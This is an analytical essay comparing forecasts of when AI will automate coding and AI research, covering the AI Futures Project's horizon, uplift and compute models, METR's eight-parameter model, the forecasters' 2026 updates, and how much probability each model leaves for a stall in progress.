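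One of their arguments is the one from the beginning, that an AI better than people at every length of task would have an infinite horizon. It fails if even such an AI succeeds less and less often as tasks get longer. Lifland's answer depends on his definition of success, which requires the AI to finish as quickly as a person would and to use no more than a proportionate amount of compute. A longer task therefore comes with a larger allowance of both. He saw three possibilities for an AI with better planning skills than people:

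- Its success rate rises with task length, and its 80% horizon is infinite.
- Its success rate falls with task length but levels off above 80%, so the horizon is again infinite.
- Its success rate eventually drops below 80%, and the horizon is finite but extremely long.

He thought the first two much more likely than the third, partly because of a thought experiment about human programmers working 100 times faster. If an ordinary programmer has a 2% chance of completing some very long task, the fast programmer can try 100 times in the same period and has an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once.

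That calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and that the programmer can recognise the one that worked. Current AI agents' attempts are far from independent, since repeated runs at a task usually either all succeed or all fail. Recognising a successful attempt is hardest on open-ended projects, which make up much of the longest work.

Even if the argument is right, it only describes the end of the curve. If someone builds an AI that outperforms people on tasks of every length, horizons must at some point grow faster than exponentially, but they could still level off for ten years before anyone builds one. The forecasters accept a weaker version of this point. They find it conceivable that growth stays close to exponential until shortly before the end, but they expect the acceleration to show earlier.

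Their other argument, discussed above, is that longer tasks mostly reuse the same skills of planning and correcting mistakes. Lifland tried to turn this into a value of *d* by estimating how much harder some doublings are than others. He got a *d* of about 0.93 by comparing the step from one hour to four hours with the step from one week to four weeks, and about 0.7 by comparing the step from one to four weeks with the step from one to four years. These intuitive estimates imply that the model's fixed 0.9 made growth accelerate too much at short horizons and too little at long ones. He called this weak evidence, but little better evidence was available.

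Titotal also pointed out that the time until the horizon becomes infinite, t₁/(1 − *d*), does not depend on where the horizon starts. An AI with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds would reach infinity on the same day as one with a horizon of 15 minutes. The forecasters replied that anyone who changes the starting horizon should also change the first doubling time. If doublings get easier as horizons grow, they must be slower for an AI with a much shorter horizon. Moving the start from 15 minutes to one millisecond, for example, adds almost 20 earlier doublings. With *d* at 0.9, a first doubling that took 5 months should then take about 40, which puts the infinite horizon 33 years away instead of four.

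This reply removes the absurd result, but the forecast depends heavily on *d*. If the first doubling takes four months, the horizon reaches infinity in 40 months with a *d* of 0.9, 80 months with 0.95, and 33 years with 0.99. Horizon data from 2025 could not have reliably distinguished these values, because all three curves begin with nearly the same doubling times.

When titotal ran the curves backwards to see whether they matched earlier models, the superexponential one fitted poorly. The forecasters traced this to an error in their program, which interpolated between the current and future research speed-ups from AI without first subtracting 1 from each. In one of Lifland and Jurkovic's examples, the speed-up halfway to the milestone came out as 3.06 instead of 1.87. With the error corrected, the superexponential curve fitted the past much better and the exponential one fitted it worse.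 The forecasters called this lucky, since they had not tested the fit before publishing.

Correcting that error made Lifland's median for the superhuman coder nine months later. The correction, changes prompted by another critic, Peter Johnson, and some of the forecasters' own changes together moved the horizon method's median from August 2027 to November 2029. They also lowered the probability of arrival by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. Most of this shift came from changing how the program handled AI's help with research, and little of it came from either side's favoured growth curve.

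Titotal's broader complaint was that many curves fit the data. Titotal drew six as examples, without endorsing any. One was a logistic curve that levelled off at an arbitrary ten hours and so never reached either forecaster's milestone. The forecasters agreed that many curves fit the same points, but they did not add one with a ceiling, although it was the only kind of the six that their model lacked.

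### Horizon and effective compute in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which replaced the earlier model at the end of December, ties the time horizon explicitly to effective compute. The first doubling of the horizon requires a certain number of tenfold increases in effective compute, the second requires *d* times as many, the third *d*² times as many, and so on. If *d* is above 1, each doubling is harder than the last. Lifland's median for *d*, the "doubling difficulty growth factor", was 0.92.

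A separate part of the model calculates the growth of effective compute from the company's compute, its human staff and AI's contribution to research. Progress can therefore slow because later doublings require more effective compute, or because effective compute grows more slowly when chips, electricity, investment or recruits run short. The older horizon method would have represented both only as a longer doubling time.

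The first of these has an enormous effect on the date. Suppose the milestone is 16 doublings away and the effective compute for the next doubling takes six months to accumulate:

| *d* | Effective compute needed, in multiples of the next doubling's | Time at steady growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 9.2 | 4.6 years |
| 1 | 16 | 8 years |
| 1.08 | 30.3 | 15 years |

Slower growth in compute would widen the differences further, because a longer path spends more of its length in the years of slow input growth. The METR researcher Thomas Kwa found that changing *d* alone could move the arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, he gives this as a reason for not using time horizons at all, because he suspects that the measure is too poorly defined to determine *d*. Users can also set *d* above 1 and then push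 the date as far into the future as they like.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project's forecasting with Lifland, ran the model with pure exponential growth and his other settings unchanged. The Automated Coder arrived in 2034, five years later than with his usual *d*. When he also used the faster doubling time seen since 2024, about four months, it arrived in 2030. But he doubted that his other settings should stay the same, because someone who believes growth is exponential probably also interprets long horizons differently, and so would change the horizon required for the milestone.

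The new model gave dates for the superhuman coder that were three to five years later than the old one. A comparison using superexponential growth in both, and Lifland's parameters, breaks down a difference of five years:

| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before the milestone | 2 years |
| Slower growth in compute and staff | 1 year |
| Experiments need compute as well as researchers | 1 year |
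| New estimates for other parameters, mostly about horizons | 1 year |

The largest change partly corrects a mistake about diminishing returns. The old model implied that if AI doubled the speed of software research once, software would improve twice as fast forever. In the new model, good ideas become harder to find, so the boost fades unless AI's contribution keeps growing. None of these changes represents a stall, but together they removed several assumptions that had kept growth in the old model from ever slowing.

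The model's equations do not include other causes of a stall. In the model, training data improves in proportion to algorithms, so examples of long projects cannot run short while algorithms keep improving. Lifland adjusted for this by judgement, moving his median from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly because of possible data bottlenecks and unknown mistakes in the model.

Kokotajlo's expectations were also more specific than the model. He wrote in December 2025 that growth would more likely than not slow in the next year or two, because reinforcement learning could not keep taking a larger share of compute. He also considered representing new techniques as a yearly chance that the slope of the trend changes. That would have been close to Ge and colleagues' account, in which growth fades unless another technique arrives. The published model uses a smooth curve instead, so none of its runs show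 progress stopping for two years and then resuming.

### Replacing horizons with uplift

By August 2026 the forecasters had found a way to rely less on *d*. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimate how much AI speeds up an AI company's programmers, called coding uplift, and extrapolate it until it is high enough for the Automated Coder. An uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference, so they assume that the excess over 1 grows exponentially.

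The simplest version has three parameters. Kokotajlo's medians were a current uplift of 2x, a doubling time of five months for (uplift − 1), and an uplift of 20x at the Automated Coder milestone. Growing (uplift − 1) from 1 to 19 takes log₂(19), or about 4.25, doublings. At five months each, that is about 21 months, so the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder is May 2028.

The following table changes one assumption at a time:

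| Assumption | Doublings of (uplift − 1) | Months to 20x, unless stated |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 4.25 | 21 |
| The milestone requires 32x | 4.95 | 25 |
| Uplift is already 4x | 2.7 | 13 |
| Uplift is only 1.04x | 8.9 | 44 |
| Each doubling takes 10% longer than the last | 4.25 | 25 |
| Every doubling takes ten months | 4.25 | 42 |
| Uplift levels off below 20x | | never |

This method depends much less on the choice of milestone than the horizon method did. Raising the required uplift from 20x to 32x, the median in the full AI Futures Model, adds less than four months to the forecast. In the horizon method, by contrast, Lifland's 2025 range for the requirement ran from one month to 1,200 years, a difference of almost 14 doublings. A gradual slowdown also causes less delay over four doublings than over sixteen. If each doubling takes 10% longer than the last, four doublings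 take only about four months longer.

The current value of the uplift is especially uncertain. The 4x figure is the average answer from Anthropic employees in an April survey. The 1.04x figure is the low end of a METR study's result, which METR thought was biased downwards because programmers who valued AI highly were less willing to take part. The growth rate is almost as uncertain. In Anthropic's surveys, uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so the excess over 1x doubled about every two months. The forecasters adjusted this doubling time to 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview was unusually good for its date. Kokotajlo then chose five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower.

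In the simple method, a stall would appear as a change in the doubling time. If AI agents stopped improving, the excess over 1 would stop growing. Surveys of programmers might show this sooner than measurements of time horizons, because METR can barely measure horizons of several work weeks. But the method treats the doubling time as constant, so a forecaster has to notice the slowdown and change it by hand. The method also has no parameter for the last row of the table.

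Uplift has a ceiling if AI can never do some of the work. If AI does 90% of a programmer's work instantly but can never do the other 10%, the programmer finishes in a tenth of the time, and further improvement on the 90% does not help. In general, if AI can do a share *f* of the work, uplift cannot exceed 1/(1 − *f*), which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. An uplift of 20x therefore requires AI to do at least 95% of the work.

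The full AI Futures Model rules out such a ceiling. In it, the share of coding that AI can automate follows a logistic curve in capability, but *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* explains that the curve levels off above 100%. METR gives the default as 105%. AI therefore automates all coding at a finite level of capability, when the curve reaches about 95% of its maximum. Nobody can yet measure where the curve levels off. If it did so at 90%, Amdahl's law would cap uplift at 10x, and the model would give no date for the Automated Coder.

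Lifland and his colleagues defend their choice by saying that AI will eventually do every coding task better than people. That may well be true in the long run, but a stall concerns the methods that companies have now or will find soon, which could level off at 90% even if later methods did not. The model can represent a slowdown, which is milder than a stall. One of its settings determines whether a few coding tasks are much harder for AI than the others. If they are, AI automates most of the work early and takes far longer to automate the rest.

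Brendan Halstead, who joined the forecast in August, described one way this could happen. Uplift may require both technical skill and sound, trustworthy judgement, and more of one may be a poor substitute for the other. If judgement improves more slowly, it could become the bottleneck and slow the growth of uplift. To account for this possibility and other doubts about the model, he lowered its probabilities for 2030 and 2035 by about ten percentage points.

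The forecasters also added a third method, which extrapolates a company's revenue, and were somewhat surprised that all three gave similar dates. This agreement is weaker evidence against a stall than it is about the remaining distance, because each method sets the effective compute that the Automated Coder requires, and the same model then calculates when companies will reach it. If effective compute stopped growing, all three forecasts would be wrong. In August the forecasters were still using their compute and staff projections from the previous December. They also admitted that they might have chosen their numbers to fit what they already believed.

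They did settle one ambiguity. Before August, some of the forecasters predicted when the milestones would arrive in the real world, while others assumed that nobody would deliberately slow AI down. Their forecasts now apply only if progress goes as fast as is technically possible, so they exclude even the pauses at OpenAI in 2026.

### METR's model with eight parameters

Kwa's alternative, published in February 2026, has 8 parameters where he counts 33 in the AI Futures Model. It does without time horizons and without superexponential growth in capability. Two equations contain most of it:

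dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

f = σ(v × (log(C × S) − log E))

*S* is the efficiency of the software, *C* is compute, and *L* is the number of human researchers. *f* is the share of AI research that AI can do, and people concentrate on the rest, so the first equation divides *L* by 1 − *f*. The exponents α and ζ determine how much researchers and compute contribute, and a higher β means further improvements to software are harder to find. In the second equation, *E* is the effective compute at which AI can do half the work, and *v* sets how quickly the share rises beyond that.

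A rough calculation shows where the model's date comes from. Kwa puts *f* between 25% and 50% in January 2026, and the midpoint is 37.5%. If effective compute has to grow 20-fold to raise *f* from 50% to 73% (a *v* of 1/3), raising it from 37.5% to 99% takes about 4.5 million times as much effective compute. Kwa's starting assumptions are that compute grows 2.6-fold a year and software efficiency fivefold, so effective compute grows 13-fold a year. At that pace, the increase takes six years, until about the beginning of 2032. His simulations, in which the pace varies, also have a median in 2032.

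Input growth slows in every run. The number of researchers doubles each year until 2029 and then grows by only 10% a year. Compute growth falls to twofold a year in 2030 and gradually to 1.25-fold a year by 2058. AI does a growing share of the work, which makes up for much of this slowdown. If the growth of effective compute instead halved immediately on a logarithmic scale, to 3.6-fold a year, the rough calculation would give 2038.

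METR publishes the model with Kwa's claim that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress "hits a wall" or someone deliberately slows it. By a wall he means that compute and staff grow more slowly from about 2030, nobody finds a better architecture, and companies find nothing new to spend resources on. His model already includes the slower growth of compute and staff, and progress continues anyway. He excludes a failure to find a better architecture or new uses for resources, which he considers unlikely because companies have found several things to scale up in turn, from pretraining to reinforcement learning, and one or two more might be enough.

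The exception makes the claim much weaker than it sounds, because most people who expect a stall expect either such a failure of invention or a skill that current training can't teach. The date from Kwa's model assumes they are wrong, and his simulations do not estimate how likely that is.

Lifland objected that the model gave an implausibly high probability to 99% automation before 2040. Kwa replied that his overall view was less certain than the model's output and that he had not worked out probabilities for it. The probability is too high partly because each parameter has a triangular distribution, which gives no probability to values outside its range, whereas *AI 2027* used lognormal distributions with long tails. Kwa also drew the parameters independently. In his analysis, 99% automation comes after 2036 only if AI is slow to turn capability into automation and software improvements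 also become much harder to find. Independent draws seldom produce both conditions, but a single factor, such as AI lacking good research judgement, could cause both.

The two also disagreed about whether uplift narrows the range of dates. Kwa argued that recent uplift already counts against the latest dates. If AI could do at most 20% of the research in early 2025 and 37.5% a year later, its share was rising too fast for an Automated Coder to arrive as late as 2049. Lifland thought there was too little evidence about current uplift, or about the curve it follows, to conclude this. Kwa's inference would also fail if progress stalled, because a steep rise up to 2026 does not establish that the rise will continue.

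### Which models allow a ceiling?

The models differ in where a stall can appear:

| Model | How a stall enters | What it excludes | Ceiling below the milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, horizon method | Parameter value: 10% of runs have ever longer doublings | Deliberate slowdowns, catastrophes, supply disruptions | No |
| *AI 2027*, benchmark method | Wide tail: gaps can take many years; compute growth halves from 2029 | The same | No, apart from a small chance in the benchmark fit |
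| AI Futures Model | Parameter value and slower inputs; forecasters widen the tail by hand | Deliberate slowdowns, explicitly since August 2026 | No |
| Simple uplift method | Parameter value: a longer doubling time | Deliberate slowdowns | No |
| METR's model | Slower inputs and slow automation | A "wall" and deliberate slowdowns | No, though automation never quite reaches 100% |

None of these models includes a stall as a separate scenario. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, the central case is a compute slowdown, but time horizons still keep growing.

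Two of the models contain a ceiling, but it comes too late to represent a stall before superhuman level. In the AI Futures Model, progress levels off at the limits of intelligence, far above the best human programmers. In METR's model, AI's share of research approaches 100% without reaching it. On a strict reading, an AI that does 99% of the work cannot replace every human engineer, but by Amdahl's law it makes them 100 times as productive, well beyond the uplift that Kokotajlo associates with the Automated Coder.

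Forecasters can still leave room for a plateau in the tail of a forecast. With Lifland's settings in December 2025, the Automated Coder arrived by 2062 in 90% of runs, and he moved that date to 2085 by judgement. The last 10% then covers both arrival after 2085 and no arrival at all, and a reader cannot tell how it is split between them.

A forecaster could easily add a ceiling by making some runs never reach the milestone. For example, a 20% chance that progress levels off below the milestone would mean that one run in five never reaches it. The overall median would move to the date by which 62.5% of the other runs had reached it (0.5/0.8), usually a fairly modest delay. The 90th percentile would have no date, since only 80% of runs would ever reach the milestone.

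## How much probability do forecasts leave for a stall, and how have they fared?

Since none of these models has a ceiling below the milestone, any allowance for a plateau has to come from the late part of a forecaster's own range of dates. In August 2026 the three authors of *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* published these overall forecasts for the Automated Coder (AC):

| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Wait until 90th percentile, divided by wait until median |
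|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 | 2.9 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 | 9.7 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 | 12.9 |

Kokotajlo's 90th percentile is April 2030, so he gives a 10% probability to the AC arriving later than that or never. April 2030 is 44 months after August 2026 and his median is 15 months after it, which gives the ratio of 2.9 in the last column.

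### Reading the chance of a long delay

The medians are only 26 months apart, but the forecasters disagree much more about long delays. Kokotajlo puts the chance of no AC by the start of 2030 at a little over 10%, Halstead at 40% and Lifland at 50%. Halstead also gives a 20% chance of no AC by January 2035 and 10% by January 2050. His forecast therefore implies that if there is no AC by 2030, there is an even chance that there will still be none in 2035. If there is none by 2035, there is an even chance that there will still be none in 2050. These odds make sense if he would take a long delay as evidence of a serious obstacle.

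However, a long delay doesn't require a stall. Kokotajlo treats 1.04x as roughly the lowest plausible uplift for today's agents. Starting from that value, the simple uplift method puts the AC in April 2030, which is exactly his 90th percentile, even though growth never slows in that calculation.

A stall also need not cause a long delay. Suppose there is a 30% chance that progress stalls at the start of 2027, and that a stall lasts five years on average, with the same chance of ending in any month. Only a fifth of such stalls would last until 2035, so even this high probability of a stall would add just six percentage points to the chance of having no AC by then.

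The forecasts exclude deliberate slowdowns, so estimating the chance that progress flattens for any reason requires adding the chance of a pause.

To be consistent with his late percentiles, Kokotajlo can give at most 10% probability to technical stalls that delay the AC past April 2030, whatever their cause.

### One model, three tails

The three forecasters use the same equations with different parameters, but much of the difference at the late end comes from how much each trusts the model's results. Kokotajlo became slightly more confident because three methods gave him similar dates. Halstead cut the model's probabilities by about ten percentage points because he found them too confident. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the model's probabilities before this cut were 70% for an AC by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035.

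The *AI 2027* model once gave Lifland a median of December 2028 for the superhuman coder, but he moved his own forecast to 2030 to allow for undiscovered mistakes in the model. By August 2026 he thought 2030 looked more accurate. He adjusted the new model's forecast for the same reason, but by less, because the team had tested that model better.

The late tail of Lifland's forecast is hard to explain without a near-plateau in progress. For the AC to arrive in 2070 instead of 2030, progress would have to average about a thirteenth of its pace in his median case, or the milestone would have to require about thirteen times as much progress. Whitfill and colleagues estimated that slower compute growth would delay their milestones by two to seven years, far less than forty. Lifland is in effect giving about a one in ten chance that current methods and whatever replaces them will fall short for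 decades. Kokotajlo thinks that is much less likely.

Lifland's 10% is a rough estimate. His 90th percentile was 2085 in December 2025, so it moved by about fifteen years in eight months, although there was no new evidence about the 2070s.

### The update of 10 November 2026

Less than three months after their August forecasts, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development substantially. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given only a 50% chance of an SAR before 2029. In the update, the team also gave a 35% to 65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is better than the best human experts at virtually all tasks, would arrive before 2028.

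The main reason was METR's assessment of Anthropic, from which the forecasters inferred that AI's help was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026.

They used several methods to turn the new evidence into dates:

| Method | Date for the SAR | Main assumption or weakness |
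|---|---|---|
| Extend AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 | No further acceleration |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 | Staff may exaggerate |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much research AI automates | Late 2027 | No further acceleration |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 | Depends on how much AI helped a year ago |
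| A simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 | A software-only singularity |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7x speed-up | February 2027 | The 1.7x is correct |

Research taste is skill at choosing which experiments to run. Halstead warned in August that the team was not using it to track progress. He mentioned preliminary results from P-Zero Research suggesting that Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on research-taste tasks with checkable answers.

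For the last method, the forecasters left the model and its parameter ranges unchanged and discarded every run that did not match METR's finding. In most of the remaining runs, AI already had at least the taste of a median researcher by September 2026, which is why the SAR arrived so soon. The dates became later when the forecasters also required the speed-up to have been 1.2x in May, because the speed-up in those runs was growing more slowly in November.

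This filtering treats an uncertain estimate as exact. METR would not have been surprised if progress were only 1.3 times as fast as before. If AI caused 80% of that increase, its contribution would be 1.24x, hardly more than the figure for May. If the August model was right to give a 4% probability to a speed-up of 1.7x or more, METR's findings would have to be 24 times as likely with such a speed-up as with a smaller one (0.96/0.04) to raise that probability to 50%. If they were five times as likely, it would rise to 17%. The forecasters may have had good reason to distrust their 4%, and the simpler methods do not depend on it. But those methods also extend recent growth, mostly with figures from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than six independent results would be.

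The update has even less to do with a ceiling. Every run in the model eventually reaches the milestone, so discarding the slow ones cannot show whether a plateau is likely. A forecaster might give 20% to a ceiling somewhere between today's agents and the AC. If fast progress in 2026 was just as likely with that ceiling as without it, the 20% should stay the same, and agents would reach any such ceiling sooner. The 20% should fall only if new evidence shows agents doing things the ceiling was supposed to rule out, such as choosing good experiments.

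Lifland and colleagues also examined why their model had been so wrong. They considered different parameter values and changes to its structure, but called the analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusion. Some possible causes were already in the August post. Halstead had come to expect more spending than the model's old projections assumed. He also mentioned rumoured unused gains from pretraining, which might make progress in 2026 faster than the trend. If either explains the error, AI's own contribution was smaller than 1.7x and the SAR may be further away.

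### Did they over-correct?

Twelve days later, Tadepalli (2026) argued in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that people were changing their forecasts too quickly. In an earlier explainer, he had largely endorsed METR's findings and shown that AI's help alone could explain Anthropic's acceleration if it made each researcher seven times as fast. He now found that figure implausible because, by his calculation, it would mean that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experimental compute, than give up frontier models.

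OpenAI's researchers had valued frontier models at far less, 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its compute. Tadepalli converts these answers into a speed-up of about 1.3x per researcher, which would make overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast. But the survey compared frontier models with GPT-5.2, an older model already useful for coding, so the speed-up over working without AI must be larger than 1.3x. Tadepalli expects the true effect to be somewhat higher than the survey implies.

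More experimental compute could account for some of the rest. Ryan Greenblatt's model predicts that progress would be 1.24 times as fast if experimental compute grew at twice its usual rate. Multiplying this by the survey-based effect gives about 1.4x, which is below METR's 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 but inside the wider range METR would not find surprising. Tadepalli has shown that AI's share could be much smaller than 80%, but has not fully explained METR's central estimate.

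Tadepalli also points to Google DeepMind, which he and many other observers had stopped counting as a leading lab. Its Gemini Carbon and Gemini Neon models then did very well on benchmarks. If AI's help with research were decisive, a company with weaker internal models should have fallen further behind. He accepts that DeepMind's internal models may still be weaker, but the gap between public models had narrowed a great deal in six months.

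One of his arguments is that AI could automate AI research and still take a long time to match experts in other fields, where data are harder to collect. This argument doesn't apply to superhuman coding, so someone who accepts it can reject the forecast of superintelligence in 2027 and still expect the Automated Coder that year.

The economist Robin Hanson, in *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, lists other explanations for METR's result. The acceleration could be a one-time jump, a result of companies training towards the benchmarks, or even a sign of diminishing returns to money and hardware. METR's evidence counts against a jump alone, but much less against training towards benchmarks. Hanson also argues that if AI made programmers much more productive, the total paid to them should have risen noticeably, and it hasn't. But if customers want only a little more software when it becomes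 cheaper, companies can meet that demand with fewer programmers, and total pay can fall. His claim that AI companies' revenue has levelled off also conflicts with Todd's estimate of eightfold annualised growth for 2026.

Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. They leave open how much AI contributed. Naam adds that much of the acceleration visible in Anthropic's public models came from catching up with its competitors.

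thezvi has the opposite complaint, that people who made large changes because of METR's report should have made them earlier. Six weeks before the report, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5x. The forecasters might then have moved in two smaller steps, although the first would have relied on the company's own word.

The people who then raised the alarm were also less independent of one another than their number suggests. Cotra wrote that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds, and she thanked Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments on her post. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes this community as a small world and reports that most of its members still expect the extreme risks in a few years rather than a few months.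 It quotes a sceptic of intelligence explosions who objected that METR's redacted report "is missing too much". Cotra agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence. Because so many forecasts rest on one report, they will all be too early if its central estimate is too high.

### Slower dates for other milestones

Some forecasts look slower only because they are about a more distant milestone. 一色's *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* gives the December 2025 AI Futures Model's central dates as May 2031 for the Automated Coder (AC) and July 2034 for superintelligence. The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'* reported the 2034 date as the revised prediction. A reader who took that as the date for superhuman coding would see a three-year delay that the model did not predict.

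A commenter on the team's April post, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), gave a median of early 2031 for full automation of AI research, a milestone closer to the SAR than to the AC. The commenter's 25th percentile was mid-2028, which leaves a 75% chance of a later date. After looking more closely, the commenter moved to slightly longer timelines overall, expecting the AC sooner than Lifland did but TED-AI later, and said these views were not very stable.

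### Grading AI 2027

The *AI 2027* scenario has the longest record to check, but it was never its authors' median forecast. Kokotajlo told readers at the end of 2025 that the team's timelines had been longer than 2027 even at publication, according to The Independent. Over the following year and a half, people compared the scenario with events in at least four ways:

| When | Result | What it compares |
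|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | About one month behind | Predictions for mid-2025, checked by an outsider |
| Early 2026 | About 65% of the scenario's pace | Predictions for 2025, graded by the forecasters |
| August 2026 | Roughly 70% to 90% of its pace | A revised set of measures |
| November 2026 | Five months ahead | Only how much AI speeds up AI progress |

*Checking in on AI-2027*, an outsider's check, found that nearly every prediction for August 2025 had come true by the end of September. These were the easiest predictions to verify.

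The forecasters first graded their own predictions at 65%, but results varied widely between measures. AI companies' revenue had reached 80% of the predicted level, while uplift had reached only 17%. Part of the shortfall in uplift came from the starting estimate, because the scenario appeared before METR published a study in which AI slowed programmers down. The AI Futures Project later concluded that its figure for early 2025 had been too high, and that uplift in late 2025 was about what it had assumed for the start of that year.

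The higher grade in August reflects changes in grading as well as any speedup in progress. The forecasters had dropped some old predictions about benchmarks and compute and had begun to grade uplift inside companies separately from uplift for the public. The result also depended on which measures they included and how they averaged them.

Converting such a grade into a date assumes that the pace will last. In the August post's calculation, the AC would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace and in early 2028 at 60%. Both dates imply that the scenario reaches the AC about 20 months after its publication in April 2025. On that basis, the date would be about February 2027 at 90% and about the end of October 2027 at 65%. Even at 60%, the delay is less than a year and a half, because a constant percentage cannot represent a stall.

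By November the forecasters judged that AI's contribution to progress was five months ahead of the scenario, though in the first grading a similar measure had been far behind it. The change came partly from better agents and partly from better evidence about a single company. Other parts of the scenario may still be late. In August the forecasters had found no sign that China had consolidated its AI projects, which the scenario describes for mid-2026.

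### How far to trust a stall probability

During 2025 Kokotajlo's forecasts moved later, and in 2026 they moved much earlier. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that his median for the AC had moved from late 2029 in December 2025 to mid-2028 by April. Much of the change came from faster growth in the time horizons METR measured. Kokotajlo had also cut the 80% horizon he thought the AC would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. This cut removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the four-month doubling time he was using.

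By August Kokotajlo put the chance that the AC would arrive after late 2029 at a little over 10%, down from 50% eight months earlier. There is a limit to how much a well-calibrated forecaster's probabilities should move on average. If a probability starts at *p* and ends at 0 or 1 once the answer is known, the squares of its changes should add up to p(1 − p) on average, which is 0.25 for a starting value of 50%. A fall from 50% to 12% contributes 0.14, more than half of that total. One such fall does not show that Kokotajlo was badly calibrated, as he may have had unusually informative evidence. If he later moved most of the way back, that would suggest he had reacted too strongly to the latest models.

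Forecasters can check their expected dates against new AI models every few months, but they have no comparable check on the chance of a plateau lasting decades, and their forecasting model cannot calculate it. If the estimated chance of missing a date only a few years away can fall by a factor of four in eight months, Lifland's 10% chance of an AC arriving after 2070 could reasonably be 3% or 30%.
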